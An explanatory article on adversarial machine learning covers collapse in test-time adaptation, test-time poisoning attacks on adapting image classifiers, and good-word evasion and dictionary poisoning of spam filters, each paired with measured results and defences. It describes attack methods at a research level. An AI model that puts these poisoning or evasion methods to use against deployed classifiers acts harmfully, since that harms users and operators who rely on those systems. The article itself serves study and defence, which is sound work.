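Some neural networks train on their own predictions while in use. In *test-time adaptation*, a trained network updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it is classifying, without access to its original training data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that change the normalisation layers, the prompts, small add-on modules, the inputs or all of the network's weights.

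Researchers usually test these methods on photographs with artificial damage. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to photographs from 1,000 classes, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same to small images from 10 and 100 classes. The damage changes the images but not their correct classes, so the network may be able to adapt without labels.

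### Recomputing the statistics

Between its input and its output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. *Batch normalisation* puts each kind of activation on a standard scale:

ĥ = (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here h is the activation, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary use, μ and σ² are averages that the network stored during training. Test-time adaptation first replaces them with the mean and variance of the current batch of inputs.

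Suppose an activation had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. Fog then reduces the contrast of every photograph, which lowers the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 1. An activation of 7 is above average for a foggy day, but normalizing it with the stored statistics gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, so the later layers receive it as an unusually low value. Normalizing it with the statistics of the current batch gives (7 − 6)/1 = +1.

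This correction needs no labels or training, but it makes each result depend on the other inputs in the batch. If an activation is high for dogs and nine out of ten photographs in the batch show dogs, the batch mean rises almost to the typical value for a dog, so the dogs' activations look average.

### Making predictions more confident

Tent, a widely used method from 2020, adds a second step. After normalisation, the network multiplies each activation by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent adjusts these scales and shifts by gradient descent, so that the network's predictions become more confident. Its loss function is the *entropy* of the prediction,

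H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. With two classes and a probability p for the first, this becomes

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the network is certain of either class.

Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives a foggy photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat. Its score for "cat" is z = log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.405, and the gradient of the entropy is

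dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p) = −0.097

If gradient descent could change the score directly, one step of size 1 would raise it to 0.503, a probability of 62.3%. After ten steps the network would give the dog a 90% probability of being a cat. If it had started at 60% for "dog", the same ten steps would have raised the probability of the right answer to 90%. The formula contains no true label, so each step raises the probability of whichever class is already more likely.

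Tent can still correct errors because all the images share the same scales and shifts. If most images in the batch are easy and the network classifies them correctly, a change that makes the network more certain about the clear images of dogs may also move the foggy one towards "dog". A spam filter benefits in the same way when it learns the word "invoice" from messages about gift cards.

Confident errors are harder to correct. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* that the entropy gradient fades as a prediction becomes certain. In the cat example, its size is 0.097 at a probability of 60%, peaks at 0.224 near 82%, and falls to 0.0009 at 99.99%. At that point, the usual loss for labelled data would produce a gradient of almost 1 from the true label "dog", about a thousand times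 as large. The photograph's own entropy gradient, whatever its size, never pushes the score back towards the correct class. Only the other images can do that, and for a confident error they have to move the score a long way.

Adaptation can greatly reduce error on short streams. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tent reduced a network's error rate from 43.5% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 45.7% to 31.4% on CIFAR-100-C. The gain was smaller for a vision transformer, a different kind of network, on ImageNet-C, where error fell from 55.8% to 51.0% in published results. Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to recompute, which may explain part of the difference.

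### How one class takes over

Tent minimises the entropy of a network's predictions. If a network labels every image a cat with complete certainty, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *Collapse*, in which an adapting model puts almost all inputs into one or a few classes, is therefore one of the best solutions under Tent's loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that an imbalance between two classes can be enough to cause it. In their simplified model, n₀ inputs start with a score of −a and n₁ inputs start with +a, and an update can only add the same number b to every score. If the first group is larger and a is at most about 0.77, gradient descent on the average entropy, with any step size, keeps lowering b until every score in the second group is negative.

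For example, suppose a batch contains 80 cats and 20 dogs, and the network classifies each of them correctly with 60% confidence. Each cat pulls the shared shift towards "cat" and each dog pulls it equally hard towards "dog", so the 80 cats outweigh the 20 dogs. With a step size of 1, the first step lowers the network's confidence that each dog is a dog from 60% to 58.6%. That weakens the dogs' pull and strengthens the cats', so the next step is larger. After five steps, the network classifies all 20 dogs as cats, and from then on they also pull the shift towards "cat".

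With 50 cats and 50 dogs the pulls cancel out, but the balance is unstable because the slightest shift towards one side strengthens the pull towards that side. The number of images that the network *predicts* as cats also matters, so a biased network can start this shift even when the stream is balanced.

The limit of 0.77 on a corresponds to a confidence of about 68%. If the network starts with 95% confidence in all 100 images, and the steps are small, the shift stops at about −1.4, and the network still classifies the dogs as dogs with a confidence of about 83%. In this model, a minority class can survive only if the network starts out recognising it confidently. Drift, which is the reason for adapting, lowers that confidence and so makes a minority class less likely to survive.

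Wang and colleagues study networks that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. They reset the network after each image, so errors cannot build up along a stream. On photographs of skin lesions, where the background usually fills most of the image, they measured how well the marked area matched the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The unadapted network scored 0.486 and Tent 0.427. Another method, which minimises entropy by changing the network's text prompts, scored 0.006 because it missed almost every lesion. They found that in one step of this kind, 99.2% of the change in the pixels' scores was a shift common to all pixels, as in the simplified model. On a more balanced set of everyday photographs, Tent did slightly better than the unadapted network.

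Their remedy replaces entropy with pseudo-labels for the most confident pixels and gives the object and the background equal total weight. This raised the score on the lesions to 0.587. Without the equal weighting, the method scored 0.003.

### Controlling the mix of pseudo-labels

In a stream, the updated weights carry over to the next batch, so a small bias can grow for a long time. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, track this with a measure of how many classes the network is effectively using:

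C_eff = exp(−Σ p̄_c log p̄_c)

Here p̄_c is the average probability of class c over a window of recent predictions. C_eff is 1,000 if the network uses 1,000 classes equally, and 50 if it uses only 50 equally. A single dominant class lowers C_eff sharply. If one class gets half of the total probability and the other 999 share the rest equally, C_eff is only about 63.

C_eff is computed without labels, so it cannot be used to tell whether the predictions are right. A low value is correct when the stream contains few classes, and a network can predict every class equally often and still misclassify every image. Amar and Lindenbaum therefore report C_eff with the error rate, and find that errors tend to rise as C_eff falls.

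Their proposed control, SCALAR, adjusts the pseudo-labels before the network trains on them. It keeps a queue of recent predictions and rescales them until every class has its target share of the total, which by default is the same for all classes. Suppose the queue holds four images with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% for "cat". The probabilities add up to 3 cats and 1 dog, and the target is 2 of each. SCALAR multiplies the cat probabilities by 2/3 and the dog probabilities by 2, then rescales each image so that its two probabilities add up to 1. The cat probabilities are now 75%, 57%, 44% and 33%. The images keep their ranking, but the two that looked least like cats now count as dogs. SCALAR repeats these steps a few times and mixes the adjusted labels with the adaptation method's usual loss.

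The most interesting test is on EATA, a 2022 method that already has some protection. EATA updates on an image only when the network's prediction is fairly confident and differs enough from its recent predictions. Amar and Lindenbaum ran it with a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They made some classes 25 to 250 times as frequent as the others, and changed which classes were frequent and by how much whenever the type of damage changed. They counted a run as collapsed if the network afterwards misclassified more than 95% of undamaged images.

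EATA didn't collapse at a learning rate the researchers had chosen for stability. At a rate 60 times as high, it collapsed in 4 of 8 runs without SCALAR and in none of 8 with it. The researchers ran similar tests with Tent on a balanced stream and with a *teacher–student* method on an imbalanced one. In teacher–student methods, one copy of the network, the student, learns from pseudo-labels supplied by a second copy, the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's.

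| Method and speed | Collapsed runs, without SCALAR | Collapsed runs, with SCALAR | Average error, without SCALAR | Average error, with SCALAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA, stable | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| EATA, aggressive | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Teacher–student, slow | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| Teacher–student, fast | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 86.8% | 48.1% |
| Tent, best speed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67.5% | 66.5% |
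| Tent, fast | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 95.9% | 69.8% |

Eight runs are few, but the other two methods show the same pattern, so SCALAR probably prevents collapse in these settings. Amar and Lindenbaum ran all their EATA experiments without the method's penalty on changes to weights that mattered for the original training data. The complete EATA might have collapsed less often.

The aggressive settings are also extreme, with the fast version of Tent using 600 times its best learning rate. In all three pairs, adapting slowly without SCALAR gave a lower error than adapting fast with it. SCALAR is therefore most useful as a safeguard against choosing too high a learning rate, which is an easy mistake to make without labels. Avoiding collapse also does not prove that adaptation was worthwhile. Amar and Lindenbaum give no error rate for an unadapted network on the imbalanced streams. On the balanced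 version of ImageNet-C, the unadapted network's error is 55.8%, slightly lower than the 57.0% of aggressive EATA with SCALAR.

Equal shares are the wrong target when some classes never appear. In another test, only 50 of the 1,000 classes occurred, and the stream went through the same images five times. EATA at a moderate learning rate improved from 51.2% error in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth. With SCALAR and equal shares, its error reached only 48.7%, because the control kept assigning probability to the 950 missing classes. With the true shares as the target, its error reached 42.6%. But an operator without labels doesn't know the true shares, and an opponent can cause those shares to change from week to week. A malware detector that aimed for equal shares would be badly wrong if 4% of apps were malicious.

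### Adapting for a long time

Early tests of adaptation mostly used short streams with a single kind of drift. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in which the damage to the images changes continually, and ran the leading methods for much longer. All but one eventually collapsed, including some designed to resist collapse, and did worse than a network that never adapted.

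Press and colleagues also tested a deliberately simple alternative, RDumb, which adapts as usual but periodically returns the network to its original weights. It did at least as well as the leading methods on every benchmark they considered. Each reset discards everything the network has learned while adapting, good and bad, so RDumb's success suggests that the accumulated updates were worth little or nothing by the time they were discarded.

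Two papers from 2026 examine the weaknesses of fixed resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset, since the network has to start adapting again. The best interval between resets probably also differs from one stream to another. Earlier evidence for long-run decline came from artificially damaged images, and the paper also finds it on collections of images in other styles, such as drawings. It finds the same decline in newer teacher–student methods, although the slow-moving teacher should in theory prevent it. Its proposed method performs about as well as RDumb and has no reset interval to tune.

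*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) keeps RDumb's resets but triggers them when the entropy or distribution of the predictions suggests that adaptation has become harmful. In nine runs of a million images each, its accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than RDumb's. The test used one benchmark at one level of difficulty.

Over the standard short streams, adapting the network usually works better than leaving it unchanged, sometimes by a wide margin. Over long streams, most of the methods that Press and colleagues tested ended up worse than no adaptation, and the lasting gains have come from methods that limit how far the network can move from its starting point. None of this evidence covers images chosen to do harm.

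### Unlabelled inputs as poison

A network that adapts at test time trains on the inputs it receives, so an attacker can poison it just by submitting inputs.

An attacker can use the batch statistics to change the input that later layers receive for a photograph, without altering the photograph itself. In the foggy example, the activation had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so a photograph with an activation of 7 got a normalised value of +1. Suppose an attacker fills half of the batch with images whose activations average 9, with the same standard deviation. The batch mean rises to 7.5 and the standard deviation to 1.8, so the same photograph now gets (7 − 7.5)/1.8 = −0.28. If the network also takes a gradient step, the attacker's images influence the new weights as well.

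Tong Wu and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2023, called the Distribution Invading Attack. It can target particular classes, but its *threat model*, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, favours the attacker. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, describe it as requiring full knowledge of the network and access to the victims' data. The test-time poisoning attack that Tianshuo Cong and colleagues published in 2024 requires much less. The attacker prepares the poison on a stand-in model without seeing other users' data, but can only make the network worse overall. Iftee and colleagues write that both attacks can do substantial damage with only a small number of malicious inputs.

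Attacks that push a whole class towards one label are fairly easy to notice, because that label suddenly becomes very common. Nguyen and Nguyen designed a less noticeable attack, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen label only to images that contain a *trigger*, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that a victim's camera records. The network has no hidden flaw before the attack, whereas an ordinary backdoor attack plants one during training.

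The attacker in this threat model has a copy of the original network, for example because it is public, and can submit images to the shared service. They can't see or change other users' images, and they don't know which adaptation method the service uses or how the network's weights have changed since deployment. Their images have to be in the same batch as the victim's.

In the main experiments, half of each batch of 200 images came from the attacker. The attack made the network assign the chosen label to 79% to 96% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C, and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, at most 4% of the triggered images got that label. Two earlier attacks on whole classes, in their original form, reached at most 9%.

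Half of every batch is a large share for an attacker to supply to a busy service. The attack's average success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that the attack weakens further as the share becomes very small.

The attack hardly changed the overall mix of predicted labels, which diverged from the normal mix by 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for one of the earlier attacks. A measure of class use such as C_eff would probably not detect it. But the attack made the network less consistent in how it classified an ordinary image and a slightly altered copy of it, by about as much as the earlier attacks did. A version that gave equal priority to staying hidden left much weaker traces, but succeeded only 38% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test monitors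 that look for changes over time or for unusual activations, so the claim that the attack is hard to detect holds only for the signals they measured.

### Defences against poisoned batches

Nguyen and Nguyen tried several existing defences. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | Wave pattern | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tent) | 89.6% | 79.3% |
| Updating only on confident images (EATA) | 90.2% | 80.3% |
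| Normalising with medians instead of means (with Tent) | 78.0% | 71.9% |
| Removing suspected triggers from images (with Tent) | not tested | 51.5% |
| Averaging the weights over time (CoTTA) | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| The same, after the attacker adjusts the poison | 41.4% | 41.6% |

Confidence filters fail because the attacker's images get more confident predictions than ordinary ones do. The filter removes uncertain images, which are a problem when nobody is attacking, and lets the poison through. Medians are a natural choice against extreme values, but they help little when half of the batch is hostile. (How well they work against a smaller share is a separate question, and the more relevant one for most services.)

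Averaging the weights worked best. CoTTA is a teacher–student method, so a single batch moves the teacher only slightly. But the attacker regained much of the attack's effect with a simple change that used no knowledge of the defence, so an operator should expect a figure closer to 41% than to 13%. An attacker who optimised the poison against CoTTA might do better still.

An operator could also process each user's images in a separate batch. This would prevent an attacker's images from affecting the victim's batch statistics, though smaller batches give noisier statistics. The attacker could still affect the victim's predictions if the updated weights carried over from one user to the next.

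Iftee and colleagues show how the effects of poisoned images can spread between devices through weights alone. In their experiments, ten devices adapt to their own images without ever sharing a batch. Each sends its weight changes to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. Five of the ten devices are malicious and poison half the images in each of their batches, so a quarter of all images are poisoned. The attacker sees only the combined model that the server sends out.

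On CIFAR-100-C, the attack raised Tent's error rate on the honest devices from 31.9% to 44.9%. A network that never adapted had an error rate of 46.8% on the same devices, so the attack removed most of the benefit of adapting. It raised CoTTA's error rate from 34.1% to 49.3%, which is worse than not adapting. The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10-C, where Tent's error rate under attack was 22.1% and CoTTA's was 25.2%, both far below the unadapted network's 43.3%.

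CoTTA was the best defence against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack but did worse than Tent against this one. Iftee and colleagues attribute its weakness to the fact that it updates more weights. The two attacks also have different aims, since one is meant to change the labels of a few chosen images and the other to make the network worse for everybody. That a defence works against one kind of poison is therefore poor evidence that it will work against another.

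The same experiments included the two older attacks, adapted to this setting. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, the Distribution Invading Attack raised the honest devices' error only to 34.1%, while the attack by Cong and colleagues raised it to 43.1%. The Distribution Invading Attack relies on sharing a batch with its victims, so its weak result is unsurprising.

Tent's average error on CIFAR-100-C under attack also rose from 36.5% with batches of 200 images to 53.0% with batches of 10, measured on the unpoisoned images across all ten devices. Each poisoned image has more influence on the update in a small batch. With the smaller batches, the devices also exchanged weights 1,500 times instead of 75, which gave the poison more opportunities to spread.

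## Evasion of a classifier whose weights keep changing

An attacker can also disguise the input without tampering with the training. Suppose a linear filter blocks every message that scores 2 or more, and a spammer's message scores 4. The spammer knows some "good" words, each with a weight of −0.5, and adds them to the message. Four of them lower the score to 2, so the filter still blocks the message. A fifth lowers it to 1.5, and the filter delivers the message.

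A recipient reports the message, and the filter makes a perceptron update with a step size of 0.1. The message contains ten words of its own and the five good words, so the update adds 0.1 to fifteen weights. The same message now scores 3.0, and the filter blocks further copies. Five fresh good words would no longer get the message through, because its own words now add up to 5, so the spammer needs seven.

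This improvement also makes the filter block some legitimate mail. Suppose a shop's order confirmation contains the same five good words, and its other words, none of which occur in the spam, have weights that add up to 4.2. The update raises the message's score from 1.7 to 2.2, so the filter blocks it. If the customer never opens the spam folder, the filter receives no correction.

### Good words against real filters

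In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words such an attack takes. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. The *naive Bayes* filter weights each word separately by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The *maximum entropy* filter, a form of logistic regression, fits all the weights together. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects the volunteers' labelling errors.

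The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages the attacker had to send to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
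| Searching for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

For the first attack, Lowd and Meek chose words that were much more common in sources such as news articles than in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words were counterproductive because so much spam already contained them.

The other two attacks use the filter's decisions. The attacker starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and changes words one at a time until the decision flips. This produces a message that the filter barely blocks. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. To rank the good words, the attacker tests them against bad words of different strengths.

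The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was easier to fool with test messages. Adding the single most effective good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to passing the maximum entropy filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages, in which they had disguised the spam with good words. They duplicated these messages to give them extra weight.

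| Fall in blocked spam under attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First good words, original filter | 62.5% | 99.8% |
| First good words, retrained filter | none | none |
| Best good words, original filter | 87.2% | 99.9% |
| Best good words, retrained filter | none | 0.15% |

Retraining therefore removed almost all of the damage, and the filters also blocked slightly more undisguised spam than before. But the experiment did not include a new search for words against the retrained filters. Its results also cover only spam, so they don't show what happened to mail like the order confirmation.

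### Anticipating the cheapest disguise

Retraining of this kind needs examples of the attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, instead calculated what the attacker would do and designed the filter for that. Their game has three moves:

1. The designer trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has disguised.
2. The spammer, who knows every weight, finds the cheapest change that gets each spam message delivered. They make the change if it costs less than delivery is worth.
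3. The designer, who knows the spammer's costs and gains, works out which disguised messages will arrive and changes the filter accordingly.

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for a delivered spam message and lost 1 for each added word. With the numbers from the opening example, a message that scores 4 needs five added words, so the spammer disguises it. A message that scores 15 would need 27, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

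For the third move, let A(x) be the message that the spammer sends in place of x. The probability that a spam message arrives as x′ is then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

A message with just enough good words to fall below the old threshold becomes suspicious, because spammers would turn a lot of their spam into messages like it. Having far more good words than necessary doesn't make a message suspicious, since a spammer has no reason to add the extra ones.

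Oddly, the formula also gives a probability of zero to blatant spam that would have been easy to disguise, because the spammer in the model would have disguised it. If a real spammer didn't bother, the filter would deliver the spam. Dalvi and colleagues mention only this assumption's benefit, that the filter wrongly blocks fewer legitimate emails.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with false positives weighted ten times as heavily as false negatives. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. In both attacks, the spammer followed the predicted strategy exactly.

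Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, with the spammer targeting a naive Bayes model of the latest filter. The good words the spammer added became common in spam, so they stopped working after the next update and the spammer switched to others. By the following update, the first words had disappeared from spam and worked again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. A spammer who noticed this pattern would need only two lists of words. The pattern depends on training each new model on the latest round alone, so keeping some older mail should dampen it, but would also slow adaptation to other changes.

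### Who moves last, and who knows what

In Dalvi's model, the designer moves last, but a spammer can usually test a filter after it is deployed. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer studied two other orders of play. In their 2009 model, both sides choose at the same time. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Brückner and Scheffer gave conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium. If there were several, the designer might prepare for one while the spammer played another. Their 2011 model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which the designer commits to a filter first and the spammer can see it before responding.

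*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, also has the designer move first. The main difference is that honest people adapt too. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 5, and every applicant is willing to raise their apparent score by up to 2. If the lender sets the threshold at 7, exactly the right applicants get loans, but those with true scores between 5 and 7 have to pay for cosmetic improvements to get loans they already deserved. Raising the threshold works badly for spam filtering, because most honest senders don't rewrite their mail to suit a filter.

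| Model | Order of moves | What the attacker or applicant knows | What the designer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Designer responds to the attack | The original filter, but not that the designer will respond | The attacker's costs, gains and strategy |
| Brückner and Scheffer, 2009 | Simultaneous | The designer's aims, but not the chosen filter | The attacker's aims, but not the chosen attack |
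| Brückner and Scheffer, 2011 | Designer first | The deployed filter | The attacker's aims |
| Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues | Designer first | The deployed classifier | What it costs people to change their features |

The last two models suit a filter that stays the same long enough for spammers to study it, while the 2009 model is closer to one that changes before they can. All four models make a strong assumption about spammers, which is that the designer knows what they want and what they lose by making changes.

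### Why concentrated weight is fragile

Other defences need less knowledge about the attacker. Suppose two filters both give a spam message a score of 4 and block at 2 or more. In the first, the word "prize" contributes 2.5 of the 4 points, so writing "pr1ze" gets the message through. In the second, eight words contribute 0.5 each, so the spammer has to misspell five. In general, if every weight is between −c and c and a message is g points above the threshold, the attacker has to change at least g/c words.

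Ordinary training isn't designed to limit c. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) argues that a model has to be concise to avoid overfitting its training data, and that concise models often depend on only a few features. Globerson and Roweis (2006) note that *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights during training, is the common way to spread weight more evenly. They consider it too generic and instead train the classifier to withstand an opponent who deletes the features whose loss would harm it most.

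Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed several ways to even out the weights. One is to train many linear classifiers, each on a random selection of the features, and average their weights. When a selection leaves out a strong word, the classifier trained on it gives more weight to the weaker words.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested this method and *bagging*, a related method that gives each classifier a random sample of the training messages instead. They trained on 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000. Their measure of evenness, E, is 0 if one word has all the weight and 1 if all words have equal weight.

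Bagging raised E from 0.309 to as much as 0.346 for logistic regression, and from 0.233 to as much as 0.274 for a *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by the widest margin. Bagging made both classifiers harder to evade, even when the attacker knew all the weights. Accuracy on undisguised mail rose slightly. Random selections of features helped logistic regression a little but never made the SVM harder to evade. In every case, an attacker who was persistent enough still got all the spam through.

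In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin is a linear SVM whose features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. They trained a version with upper and lower limits on every weight. In simulated attacks, this version was harder to evade than the ordinary one and than earlier classifiers designed to resist evasion, but it detected slightly less malware when nobody was attacking.

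Lowd and Meek's results suggest that a filter loses more accuracy the more it is protected against attack. When they used stronger regularisation in the maximum entropy filter, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected even stronger regularisation to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

Spreading weight evenly across features is also the wrong defence against some attacks. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) finds that the best form of regularisation depends on the kind of attack. Large individual weights help an attacker who changes a few features completely. But an attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount ε can lower the score by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which depends on the total absolute weight, not on how evenly it is spread.

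### Does online updating spread the weight?

Multiplicative updates, such as Winnow's, concentrate weight on words that recur in the filter's mistakes faster than a perceptron's additive updates do. In the earlier comparison, five missed fake invoices raised the weight of "invoice" to 5 in a perceptron and to 32 in Winnow. Suppose each of those messages also contained nine words that occur nowhere else. The perceptron would give each of these 45 words a weight of 1, leaving "invoice" with 10% of the total weight. Winnow would give each a weight of 2, leaving "invoice" with 26%.

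Additive updates also concentrate weight on a few features, but more slowly. SpamAssassin used a perceptron to set the points for its rules, but according to Biggio and colleagues, its developers adjusted the points by hand because they did not trust the perceptron's values to withstand attacks. In the same paper, the logistic regression filter, trained by online gradient descent, had more even weights than the SVM. The online updates may not be the reason, because the two filters also used different loss functions. A fair test would train the same classifier once on all the data at once and once message by message.

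Good-word attacks can make the weights of a filter's good words more even. Spammers use the strongest good words first, so corrections weaken those words first. In the opening example, the weights of five good words went from −0.5 to −0.4, while the unused good words kept their full weight. But the same update also added weight to the ten words of the spam message, some of which may already have been the filter's strongest evidence of spam.

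### Racing the attacker

A filter that keeps changing isn't necessarily hard to attack, because an attacker doesn't need to know most of its weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, set the attacker the more modest goal of finding a message that gets through with as few changes as possible.

One evasion method starts from any message that the filter delivers and compares it with the spam that the attacker wants to send. It tries undoing the differences one at a time and replacing each pair of them with a single different change, keeping any step after which the filter still delivers the message. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If fewer than half as many were enough, at least one of them would lower the spam score more than two of the current changes together, and the method would have found that swap.

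In the experiments, over half of the messages found were within 17% of the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more changes than the optimum. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, while the median number of changed words rose only from 23 to 34 for naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for maximum entropy. The attacks failed to start in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, though Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this.

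Randomizing verdicts gives little protection, since the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Retraining helps more, but how much depends on how fast the classifier retrains. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a spammer needs s hours to find a working list of words, and the filter needs e hours after the first use of the list to obtain labels and retrain. If the spammer begins a new search only when the old list fails, their spam gets through for a fraction

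e / (s + e)

of the time. The table assumes 4,262 test messages per search, as in the quicker attack on the maximum entropy filter, and one test per minute from each account.

| Time for the filter to learn the new words | One test account (s = 71 hours) | Ten test accounts (s = 7.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 12% |
| 1 day | 25% | 77% |
| 1 week | 70% | 96% |

A spammer with ten accounts can also search for the next list while the current one still works. If the filter takes a day to learn, the next list is always ready in time, and spam gets through continuously. A spammer could also send an entire campaign in the first hour. The operator, however, can lengthen the search time s by blocking accounts that send thousands of nearly identical messages.

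The calculation also assumes that the spammer starts from nothing after every update. Lowd and Meek leave open whether knowledge of today's filter helps against tomorrow's. It probably does, because an update after one campaign barely changes most weights, and testing an old list is much quicker than finding a new one.

The time e includes the wait for labels, so it is at least a day for a filter that updates every hour but gets its reports a day late. Updates made before the reports arrive don't shorten e, because nothing in them identifies the new words as a disguise. An operator can avoid this wait by running the search on their own filter and training on the disguised messages it produces, but that prepares the filter only for the disguises the operator thought of. Faster updates also give false reports more influence, which matters when attackers supply training examples.

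*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) uses dated Android malware to compare three policies across four kinds of classifier: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when the way new samples clustered had changed noticeably. The third policy was far more accurate than never retraining and generally within 1% of regular retraining, with fewer rounds of training. An operator can therefore skip many scheduled updates when malware is changing slowly. But as in the self-training tests, no malware author could respond to the updated classifiers. The experiment measures how well retraining keeps up with past drift, which may be slower than the drift an attacker could cause by testing each new version.

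Even instant retraining fails when the attacker copies legitimate inputs so closely that the features no longer separate the two classes. Sethi and Kantardzic call this *data nullification*, a term from Kantchelian and colleagues. The remedy is to collect new features, such as the sender's history, which takes people's time. Spreading the weight across every informative word can lead to data nullification, because it forces the spammer to imitate legitimate mail more completely. Sethi and Kantardzic would rather accept slightly easier evasion if it leaves the defender some way to detect the attack and recover.

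## Poisoning the examples a classifier updates on

In the last section, a filter that learned from one disguised spam message began to block a shop's order confirmation. The spammer gained nothing from that error, which was a by-product of evasion. An attacker can also cause such errors on purpose, by choosing messages for their effect on the filter's next update.

### Spam full of ordinary words

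Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes with a *dictionary attack*. The attacker sends spam that contains a large part of the English vocabulary. The victim trains the filter on these messages as spam, so the spam scores of ordinary words rise and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Eventually the victim turns off the filter or keeps searching the spam folder for lost messages, and sees more spam either way.

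The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, based on mail from the energy company Enron. SpamBayes trained on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam, plus the attack messages. One version of the attack used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. With 101 Usenet attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

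Suppose the word "turbine" occurs in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of the spam, so its raw score is 0. All 101 attack messages contain it. The score becomes

5,000 · 101 / (5,000 · 101 + 5,101 · 10) = 0.91

The adjustment for rare words makes little difference here. With it, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.90.

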